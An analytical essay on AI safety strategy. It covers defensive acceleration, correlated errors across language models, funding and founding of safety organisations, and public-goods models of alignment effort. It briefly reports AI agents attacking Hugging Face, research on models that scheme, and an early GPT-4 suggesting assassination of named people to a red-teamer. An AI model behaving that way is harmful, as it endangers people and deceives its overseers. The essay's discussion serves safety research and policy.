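If many people have powerful AI, some will misuse it, so those who favour many independent developers need a way to deal with misuse. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include better indoor air filtering against pandemics and software mathematically proven to be free of certain bugs. When defence is easy, people have less need of a powerful authority to protect them, and Buterin cites Switzerland as a place where mountains had this effect.

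Buterin is less sure that many AI developers would stay evenly matched. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs so that a bug in one cannot bring down the network, but one of them, Prysm, came to run more than 70% of it. Its share fell below 45% only after a campaign to get people to switch. Buterin concludes that a balance between many AIs may be inherently unstable. Although he advocates decentralisation, in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he also considered an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

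The main difficulty with d/acc is that defence may not always be easier than attack. Someone might design a new pathogen in months, while fitting air filters in every school and office would take years. Filters also do nothing about an AI system that its own developer can't control, though they protect people from those who misuse AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy based on a different forecast. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly too, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They want policy to aim for resilience, or society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

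Advocates of many independent developers argue that restricting powerful models to a few developers would reduce resilience, because each one would become a single point of failure and society would be unprepared when a model leaked. They prefer defences outside the model, such as spam filters against phishing. A model that writes an email has no way to distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, but a spam filter can check where the message came from and how many people received it.

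The argument is strong as long as adoption is slow, but AI companies adopt their own new models quickly. Even Anthropic's self-imposed wait before using a new model to help improve later ones is only 14 days. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance a long way before hospitals finish writing their procurement rules.

### Whether rivals make different mistakes

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if they work independently, but could be 1 in 10 if they all use the same method. This is the statistical case for having several independent developers. However, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 41% if they are independent and only 10% if they all succeed or fail together. Independence therefore helps when systems without the fault can make up for one that has it, but it increases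 the risk if a single faulty system is enough to cause disaster.

Existing models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the most accurate models shared the most errors even when different companies had built them on different designs.

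The researchers also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers judging independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Using different models gave the rejected applicants far fewer separate chances than it appeared to.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival companies, made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study suggests that the models err alike because they learn from much the same internet text, receive similar training on human feedback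 and share a basic architecture.

These correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect. Many people who get Australia's capital wrong say Sydney, even though they haven't copied each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions researchers choose. Giving the same wrong answers in a quiz is also very different from having the same hidden aims, and none of these studies measured whether different companies' models are misaligned in the same way. But models from different companies could easily share safety faults too if they are trained on similar data with similar methods.

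Shared errors would also limit how well rivals can expose each other's faults. Competitors have the skill to examine each other's models and a commercial motive to publicise what they find. But if they use their own models to do the examining, the results are subject to the same shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own company, so it is still better to use a judge from another company.

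### Steering many systems, and a framework that can step in

AI systems that work well individually could still cause harm together. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. No firm had planned it, and none could have stopped it alone. AI agents from many developers could interact in the same way, and correcting them would require the developers to agree. This problem can also arise with a single developer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, but OpenAI could shut them all down without needing other developers to agree.

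Spreading decisions among more people also creates risks. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) work for a company that lets large groups govern AI projects by voting over a blockchain, and they favour this approach in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* They concede that one person can pose as many voters. They also concede that a group that discovered a route to AGI would have to tell all its voters before they could decide what to do, and any of them could leak it.

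After the 2010 crash, regulators had exchanges halt trading automatically in any share whose price moved too far too fast. Trading firms stayed independent, but within a system that could halt their trading. Alex Chalmers recommends a similar arrangement for AI in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarises Chalmers as saying that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local actors and "step in when things go wrong".

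Chalmers bases his own proposal on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between them. Similarly, he would let doctors' organisations set the rules for AI in medicine, because doctors learn what works by using it. States would handle problems that no profession can, such as protecting model weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He rejects proposals to replace the large companies with small community-owned models, since someone would still have to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes.

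A reader commenting on the post reasonably objects that Ostrom's farmers wanted the water to last, while taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs. Chalmers also concedes that his scheme can't undo the concentration of frontier development. A handful of companies would still build the most powerful models, and professional bodies, insurers and public buyers could only refuse the companies' terms for using them.

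## The case for few developers and many safety organisations

One can accept that a handful of companies will build the most powerful models and still want hundreds of organisations working on safety. A new group that studies how models deceive people doesn't add to the race or give thieves another target, as long as it doesn't build frontier models. If its ideas fail, the main loss is a few years of salaries.

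### The argument for founding more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued for more AI safety organisations in 2023, shortly after he helped start Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). He accepted that people usually do better to join an existing organisation, learn from its senior staff and help it grow. But he thought existing organisations were turning away people the field needed. Apollo had just begun hiring, and he believed its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had about twice as many people who could do useful work within a month as it had posts, and about twenty times as many if he included those who would need half a year and a good mentor. He admitted he had no solid method for these estimates.

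Rejected applicants could do research alone on a grant, but few people with families or established careers will take that risk. Existing organisations could hire these applicants only by growing very fast. Hobbhahn thought 100 to 500 people worked on alignment, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. The field would have to grow roughly tenfold every two years to reach that scale by the early 2030s. He thought a handful of existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two.

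New organisations would also let the field try a wider range of approaches. A researcher with an unusual plan can't easily pursue it while managing a team that somebody else hired for a different one. Hobbhahn therefore suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year's work, even if they were fairly junior. He thought little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on safety.

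That argument assumes junior groups can produce something useful without much supervision. Hobbhahn suggested they could begin by replicating other people's results or taking on projects that older organisations wanted to hand over. This is a sensible way to train researchers, but the groups add little variety while they are doing it.

### What happened to the new organisations

The field has grown much more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. Technical staff numbers have grown by an average of 21% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about twelve years. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the September 2025 tally of organisations, lists twenty technical organisations founded in 2024 and 2025. Together they employed about 107 people, with a median of three per organisation. Goodfire and Transluce accounted for 44 of those people. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded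 in 2023, alone had 50 technical staff.

The tally shows no closures among the twenty, but a group that folded quickly might never have been listed. It omits Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to move into safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025 Arkose spoke individually to 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. It then closed for lack of money, after applying to all the major funders in its area. The tally also omits the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied American lawmakers. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* blames hiring mistakes, but also funders who prefer research to advocacy.

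Hobbhahn's own organisation has done well. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. It said demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. Investors are paying for a product that monitors AI coding agents, while donors still support its governance work and part of its research. Apollo gave one of its three board seats to an independent director who is allowed to put the mission first, though the other two directors can presumably outvote him.

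Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that by May the group had an office in San Francisco and was about to open one in Washington. It had also changed its research agenda to put studying how scheming might arise in future models ahead of testing current ones. Apollo is a good example of a young group developing its own agenda, but it turned to investors to grow.

### Founders, managers and mentors

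Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) writes that applications to MATS are rising quickly while the number of working researchers grows by only 25% a year. At that rate the field would be six times larger in eight years, and he wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger. He blames a culture that gives researchers more status and pay than founders, and grantmakers who have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and career advisers to recommend founding one. He acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

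One objection is that able founders might do more as managers at existing organisations. If every organisation grows by 10% a year, one with 200 people adds 20 jobs and one with 10 people adds one. A critic commenting on Kidd's post says anyone who merely wants the field to grow should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although the critic expects the consequences to be bad in many cases. Hobbhahn answered a similar objection in 2023, saying the answer depends on whether the manager would be allowed to hire many people and whether the existing organisation would want the founder's agenda. Another of Kidd's readers adds that an employer can usually find a manager nearly as good, but a new organisation might not exist without its founder.

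The staff sizes in the tally support the objectors. The median organisation has three staff, so a typical recent founder leads two colleagues, and a manager at a larger organisation could easily lead more. The better reason to found an organisation is to do work that nobody else is doing.

Many new groups may not pass that test. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* warns against starting "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". (Evals are tests of what models can or will do, and interp is short for interpretability, the study of how they work internally.) Six of the twenty organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 work on interpretability, so twenty new organisations do not amount to twenty new agendas. Those six may still be pursuing different ideas, though, and a young science needs people to repeat each other's experiments.

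New founders also lack mentors. A commenter with experience of the field points out that founders must constantly judge which research is worth doing, often with no clear sign when they are wrong. A start-up that makes a useless product soon runs out of customers, but a nonprofit can continue for as long as its donors like the work. Hobbhahn anticipated this worry, arguing that people learn to lead research by leading it, and that many of the best mentors work at large companies where they teach few newcomers. Pairing an inexperienced founder with an experienced one, as the commenter suggests, seems a safer way to get the same benefit.

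Kidd's critic also fears that rapid growth will lower the quality of the field, because applicants who mainly want jobs or grants will learn to imitate whatever the selectors reward. Kidd answers that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that their measured technical ability rose. The critic replies that technical ability isn't the problem, and that many recent participants can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disputes this, but he agrees that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy. They may both be right about the people they have met, since they look for different qualities.

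The disagreement matters because a skilled researcher who doesn't share the field's concerns can easily take those skills elsewhere. One commenter helped at recruiting workshops from 2018 to 2020, and their most obvious effect on anyone was that a participant left an unrelated job to make AI more capable at OpenAI. Kidd's critic expects many young founders to end up selling training material to the large developers. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that did this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Still, Hobbhahn's claim that failure has little downside doesn't account for people who succeed at making AI more capable rather than safer.

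### Safety staff wherever people use AI

A cybersecurity specialist at a software company went further in July 2026, arguing that every organisation that adopts AI needs its own safety staff. The specialist criticised the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that a product's safety is settled when it leaves its maker. Cloud computing companies secure their own machines, but a customer who leaves a database open to the public can still lose everything in it. Since 2011, American bank regulators have likewise expected each bank to check the financial models it uses, even those it buys, because a model that works for one bank's borrowers may be inaccurate for another's.

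AI agents raise the same difficulty. A developer can test an agent thoroughly and still not know that a particular bank has let it alter client records it only needed to read. The specialist would match staffing to the number of people affected. An organisation whose AI affects fewer than 1,000 people a week could appoint one part-time person with the authority to switch it off. One whose AI affects more than a million would need separate people to run the system, check it and audit the checks.

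Like Hobbhahn, the specialist thinks the field is short of paid posts rather than capable people. But under the specialist's plan, employers would pay for the posts from their own budgets, so it doesn't depend on donors. The specialist concedes, however, that no hospital or bank could undo a pandemic, so developers have to deal with any capability that could help someone start one. Someone at a bank is also badly placed to find out whether a frontier model has hidden aims. Cybersecurity is only a partly encouraging precedent, since companies that employ 1 to 1.5 security staff per hundred workers still suffer frequent breaches.

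### Shared resources for independent researchers

Independent researchers who want to study frontier models need equipment as well as salaries. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI, but they have little access to the systems that companies built on them. He proposes a research commons that would give people from many institutions frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would share the cost. Konwinski accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest developers' budgets, but he hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers towards ideas the developers overlook.

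Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez, computer scientists at Berkeley, make a related proposal in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026). They say universities no longer have the resources to train the next generation of researchers properly or to advance research on capabilities or safety, so governments have to take advice about regulation from the companies they want to regulate. They want new nonprofit institutions that work at the frontier and have permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropists. These institutions would share money, computing power and knowledge with the developers, and could let trusted researchers examine a model's internals without publishing its weights. The patent system is a rough precedent, because it gives inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions.

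Asawa and Gonzalez recognise that the frontier developers started with much the same purpose and changed when they needed more money. They think permanent backing would prevent this from happening again, now that AI's economic importance is clear. But no government can bind its successors to pay for something forever, and a company that contributes computing power can threaten to withdraw it.

Neither proposal specifies a sum. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-year survey of donors, suggests that the main philanthropic funders will give a total of about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. That could pay for researchers to study existing models, but frontier-scale computing would need money from governments or the developers.

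The proposals are also unclear about whether the new institutions would train frontier models. Konwinski says he doesn't want to recreate the frontier laboratories, yet he wants to keep the frontier open, and Asawa and Gonzalez want researchers who can advance capabilities. As with a CERN for AI, training frontier models would add another competitor, while studying other developers' models would require their permission unless a law mandated access.

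### Whether "big science" would do better

Many small groups might achieve more if they coordinated their research as well as sharing equipment. Scientists use the term "big science" for projects so large that many groups have to pool their resources, usually with government help. According to the essay that recommends this for AI safety, with CERN as its main model, different disciplines often work on the same ideas under different names without noticing, and coordination would reduce that waste.

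The essay argues that scientists rather than governments should choose the direction, because a narrow official goal could leave the field unprepared for an unforeseen danger. It suggests starting with small collaborations, such as physicists, engineers and policy experts testing a single assumption in the argument that a system is safe. As these collaborations joined up, they could eventually persuade governments to pay for shared facilities. The essay acknowledges that universities are currently unlikely to organise this themselves, and that a project led from above is more likely.

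A large project can also take money from small ones. In the 1990s physicists who studied solids and liquids told Congress that a planned particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, would take funds away from their field. Congress cancelled the project in 1993. Small safety groups could make the same complaint about a central laboratory funded by the same donors. The comparison with CERN has another weakness. Physicists can use an accelerator for decades, but AI researchers would need new chips every few years and new models even more often.

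The shared facility would fit well with many independent organisations if it only lent out machines, but if its managers also decided which questions were worth studying, one mistaken priority could spread through the whole field.

### Many organisations, one main funder

Donors can have the same effect without running a laboratory. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the following estimates.

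| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Others listed | about $30 million | about $50 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Many of the numbers are guesses based on public information. For instance, the estimate for Longview doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. Some grants are counted twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving would still be well ahead of other funders even if the errors were large.

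Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares this to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. His test is whether another funder could take over if organisations' main funder stopped funding them, and he thinks that for many organisations none could. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, makes much smaller grants on average. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations, or roughly $380,000 each (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*), while Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant was about $1.8 million.

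Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" An organisation can avoid research that its funder might dislike without being told to. The funder's blind spots can then become the field's, even if every organisation has its own director and research plan. A scandal or a fall in one donor's wealth could also hurt all of them at once, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation did on a smaller scale in 2022.

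More funders would also create problems. Lewars, who discloses that he advises wealthy donors professionally, expects new foundations to compete for the few experienced grantmakers and make worse decisions at first. They might also hire people with the same opinions. His most serious worry is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several parties can go ahead with something the others think harmful. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a dangerous project, and fifteen funders decide independently, the project has a 54% chance of being funded.

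By the same arithmetic, having several funders helps good projects that are easy to misjudge. If each funder has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting such a project, five funders deciding independently will all reject it only 3% of the time. Lewars therefore prefers a handful of large funders who share information. This seems right for most safety research, where a bad grant usually only wastes money, but less clearly right for work that could make AI more capable, where one enthusiastic donor could do real damage.

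Some established organisations have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that in 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI won commitments from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Newer groups have fewer funding options, as Arkose's closure suggests.

Much of the new money is likely to come from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lewars hopes that Anthropic's co-founders will set up foundations with their shares. He estimates the possible windfall from AI wealth at more than $37 billion. Safety organisations would then depend less on Coefficient Giving, but their income would rise and fall with the value of the companies whose models they study.

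## What kind of public good alignment is

Donors may soon have billions of dollars to spend on AI safety, and will have to choose between backing one large project and hundreds of small ones. The economics of public goods gives part of the answer. Ten households can split the price of a street lamp however they like and still get the same light, but in alignment the result doesn't always depend only on the total contributed. One good discovery may be worth more than a hundred ordinary ones, and one careless developer may cause a disaster that nine careful ones tried to prevent. Economists have a separate model for each case, and the best number of actors depends on which model fits.

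### Why small groups have an advantage

David Hume wrote in the 18th century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project ends if he drops out, but that a thousand neighbours can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes this as an early and clear statement of the problem. The economist Mancur Olson made the problem the basis of a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

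Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) illustrates how group size affects the incentive to act. If ten identical members share a benefit equally, a member who acts alone on the group's behalf gets a tenth of what the action is worth. If a million share it, he gets a millionth and has no reason to act. Members of a small group can also bargain, since each notices what the others do. Large groups usually need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Doctors' associations, for example, offer their members journals, referrals and insurance.

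Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow much more easily than a thousand people can. The five frontier developers are much closer to the first case, which is a reason to keep the number of builders small. But they had still not agreed on a common limit by the end of November 2026.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the good to pay for it alone. If one household in the dark lane valued the lamp at £700, it would pay the full £600 and the other nine would use the light for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and found it in military alliances, where the largest members tend to contribute more than their share.

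*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests that states may form a privileged group for some parts of AI safety. A great power might enforce safety standards purely to protect itself, and the rest of the world would benefit. The American government could easily afford to match the $1.8 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026. But the paper warns that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them and lose some of the benefit.

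### Three ways of combining contributions

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution may determine how much of the good everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. The largest can also determine it, as when many people pursue a single prize and only one of them needs to win it.

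In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three rules with the walls of a city. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n actors, and X is the amount of protection everyone gets.

| Rule | Formula | City walls |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | The strength of one wall depends on all its builders' work |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Attackers climb the wall at its lowest point |
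| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | The city has several walls and only the highest matters |

Varian modelled the chance that a computer system fails, so his model is easy to apply to AI. The system works with probability P(X). Actor i gains vᵢ if the system works and loses cᵢ for each unit of effort, so it chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates of real risks.

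### Total effort

Under total effort, an actor keeps working until the cost of another unit of effort equals its expected benefit to that actor. This happens when vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ, where vᵢ is the value the actor places on success, P′(X) is the amount by which one more unit raises the chance of success, and cᵢ is the cost of that unit.

As an illustration, suppose that total effort S leaves a failure probability of e^(−S), that each unit of effort costs 1, and that a failure would cost 100. A single actor who bears the whole loss stops adding effort when the marginal benefit, 100e^(−S), falls to 1. This happens at S = ln 100, or about 4.6 units, which leaves a 1% risk. If ten actors each bear a tenth of the loss, each stops when 10e^(−S) = 1, so their combined effort is only ln 10, or about 2.3 units, and the risk is 10%. The expected loss plus the cost of effort is about 12.3 for the ten actors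 together, compared with 5.6 for the single actor. If a hundred actors each bore a hundredth of the loss, none of them would make any effort.

This is the formal version of the argument that a company with most of the market has more reason to prevent accidents. But the risk rose in the example because the ten actors divided a fixed loss between them. Varian also considers newcomers who each bring their own stake. The actors' total effort then stays the same however many join, while the ideal amount of effort grows because more people would benefit from it. A company's commercial losses are like the fixed loss, since they depend on its share of the market. Its managers' interest in staying alive is more like the newcomers' stakes, since it is the same whether they have one rival or ten. The case for consolidation is therefore stronger for accidents that would mainly hurt the industry than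 for ones that might kill everybody.

When stakes are unequal, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work in Varian's model, and everyone else free-rides. If one developer in the example bore a loss of 55 and nine others bore 5 each, the large developer would work alone until the risk fell to 1 in 55, or 1.8%. Olson called this a privileged group, which requires one large member but doesn't require a monopoly.

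The actor who cares most isn't always the one who can do the work most cheaply. A university group might be able to find a certain fault for a tenth of what it would cost a developer, but gain too little to bother. Donors can correct this by paying the group. Varian also finds that when actors' costs vary, systems become more reliable as the number of actors grows, because it is more likely that one of them can do the work cheaply. That favours spreading research across many actors, since a useful idea could come from almost anywhere.

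Esteban and Ray (2001) dispute Olson's claim that smaller groups do better, and one reason to doubt it is that each extra hour of work in a day is often harder than the last. If the burden of effort x in the example is x²/2 instead of x, the single actor stops when 100e^(−S) = S. Each of the ten stops when 10e^(−S) equals a tenth of S, which is the same condition, so both arrangements leave a risk of 3.4%. Free-riding still discourages the ten, but dividing the work reduces the total burden, and here the two effects cancel out. If the burden rose faster still, the ten would do better. However, an organisation can hire more people when its staff are tired, so the burden probably rises less steeply for an organisation than for one person.

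### Weakest link

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful actor, because the extra effort protects no one. An actor that does less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs. Each therefore matches the others, up to the level it would have chosen for itself. Varian finds that when the actors are identical, the best level they can settle on is also ideal for the group, however many there are. Free-riding is much less of a problem than under the total-effort rule.

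However, the actors may settle on a much lower level of effort. If each expects the others to do nothing, none has a reason to do more. Varian shows that this problem disappears when one actor moves first and the others can see what it did. The first actor knows that the others will match a higher level of effort, so it has no reason to start low. This gives some theoretical support to a developer that adopts a safety practice publicly and hopes others will follow. In Varian's model, though, carelessness only saves effort, whereas AI developers may also get ahead of their rivals by being careless. Even without that incentive, if the least concerned developer would only ever choose a low level of effort, the others will come down to that level.

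Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on people who contributed in turn. The results strongly supported the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer also noted that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

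The weakest-link rule is harsher when every developer can cause a disaster independently, because each one adds to the overall risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the overall risk is 9.6%, compared with 1% if there were only one developer. To bring the overall risk down to 1%, each of the ten would have to cut its own risk to about 0.1%.

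When each developer can cause a disaster, the careless ones matter most but the careful ones still matter, so the table's rule, which counts only the worst developer, doesn't quite fit. Hirshleifer's correction to the article (1985) includes a formula for cases between that rule and simple addition: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where x₁ is now the smallest contribution, x₂ the next smallest, and so on. If every weight w is 1, the contributions add up, and if w₁ is 1 and the others are 0, only the smallest counts.

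If one of the ten developers had a 10% risk and the other nine 1% each, the total risk would be 17.8%. Making one of the careful developers perfectly safe would reduce this only to 17.0%, while cutting the careless one's risk to 1% would reduce it to 9.6%. A safety team may therefore do more good by helping the worst developer than by working for the best one, if the worst developer will accept its help.

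Varian's results also suggest different legal rules for the two cases. Under total effort, a court can fine whichever actor could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone has to take care, so the court should set a standard and charge the costs of a failure to anyone who fell short of it. A safety standard that applies to every frontier developer follows the same logic. But fines are no use if the failure destroys the company or the court, so for the largest risks someone has to enforce the standard in advance.

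### Best shot

A best-shot good needs only one success. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding a reliable way to align very capable systems. All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If a successful group publishes its method, the other groups' failures hardly matter.

One large project with all ten budgets would be better than the ten small groups if its chance of success were above 65%. That depends on what the extra money buys. If each tenth of the budget gave the large project another independent 10% chance, it would also reach 65%, and the structure would make no difference. The large project wins if the research needs something that no small group can afford, such as a computing cluster that costs half the combined budget, because the small groups would then have no chance. The large project loses if its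 managers spend everything on one approach, because the tenth million dollars spent on a bad idea adds very little.

The 65% also depends on the groups failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how neural networks work, the assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each group has a 50% chance of success if it is. Each group still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 20%. A hundred more groups with the same assumption could not raise it above 20%. A donor funding ten such groups would gain more from adding one that thinks the assumption is false, even if that group looked less likely to succeed.

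Groups may also try less hard when others are attempting the same thing. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because the people responsible for it rely on one another. For example, suppose somebody has to do a check that takes effort worth a tenth of the benefit to each person, and nobody knows what the others will do. One person alone always does it. Two people each skip it 10% of the time, so it goes undone 1% of the time. With ten people, each skips it 77% of the time, and it goes undone nearly 8% of the time. At those rates, nobody would gain by choosing differently.

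Hirshleifer expected people to provide even less of a best-shot good than of a total-effort one. In Varian's model they provide the same amount of each, because only one actor works in either case. Research is less vulnerable to underprovision, since most of the credit for a discovery goes to the scientist who makes it and none to one who waits. Dull work such as routine checking, repeating an experiment or maintaining a testing tool is more vulnerable, because it earns little admiration even though everyone wants it done.

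### A mixture of goods

Different parts of alignment are different kinds of public good. A published discovery is close to a best-shot good, because every developer can use it and a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Applying a discovery is closer to a weakest-link good, because a method that four developers use well doesn't protect anyone from a fifth that ignores it. Alignment also depends a good deal on total effort, since researchers find faults one at a time and build on many small results. The public-goods argument therefore favours many different attempts at discovery, unless the work needs very large equipment. For application, it favours having few developers or a common standard.

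Blomquist and colleagues make similar matches for states. They compare joint work on safety assessment standards to the control of aerosols, which needed producing and consuming countries to take part, and warn that without such cooperation developers might move to places with lighter rules. For the weakest link, they recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease control needs surveillance in every country. Their best-shot examples include formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. They recommend concentrating resources on a few such key problems and making sure everyone can use the solutions.

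That last recommendation is sound for choosing problems but doesn't settle how many groups should work on each. Funders usually don't know which approach will succeed, so several smaller attempts may do better than one large one.

Discovery and application also affect how much the other is worth. Suppose safety requires both a working method and ten developers who all apply it correctly. Ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of finding the method. If each developer has a 95% chance of applying it properly, all ten do so 60% of the time, and the overall chance of success is 39%. These figures are again only illustrative:

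| Change | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Half as many developers | 50% |
| Twice as many research attempts | 53% |
| Each developer's chance of applying the method rises to 99% | 59% |
| Half as many developers and twice as many research attempts | 68% |

The last row matches the position of people who want few developers and many safety organisations. Judging by the row above, a well-enforced standard might achieve much of the same effect without closing any company. The result in the last row would be less favourable if the developers that disappeared had been doing some of the research, as all five frontier developers do.

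### The part that companies pay for anyway

Alignment is partly a private good, because companies already pay for work that makes their models easier to sell. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) therefore advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. They accept that a funder with enough money will eventually run out of such projects and have to fund ones with more commercial value.

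A model can also do what its user asks, which is what most customers pay for, without being safe. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later trained it to refuse harmful requests. According to Guest and colleagues, a tester posing as an anti-AI radical found that the earlier version suggested assassinating leaders in the field, by name.

An alignment method that a company shares only with a chosen few is what economists call a club good. One person's use leaves no less of it for others, but the owner can exclude people, as with a satellite network. Blomquist and colleagues note that treating all safety research as a global public good might discourage companies from doing it, since they would pay for discoveries that everyone expected them to share. They call another obstacle the safety-capability paradox. Emergency shutdown mechanisms and accident response plans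 do little to make a model more capable, so developers can share them fairly freely. But research on supervising AI at tasks too hard for people to check may well make models more capable, and a government might not want a rival state to have the results.

Partial success in alignment research can make things worse. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a release would earn a company £1 billion, while an accident would cost it £10 billion and the rest of the world another £90 billion. The company will release the system if the risk of an accident is below 10%, so at 15% it waits. If researchers reduce the risk to 5%, the company releases the system and expects to gain £500 million, while everyone else faces an expected loss of £4.5 billion. More alignment research would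 eventually make the system safe enough for everyone else too. Until then, Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block releases that pose more risk than society would accept.

### Whether outside work replaces developers' own

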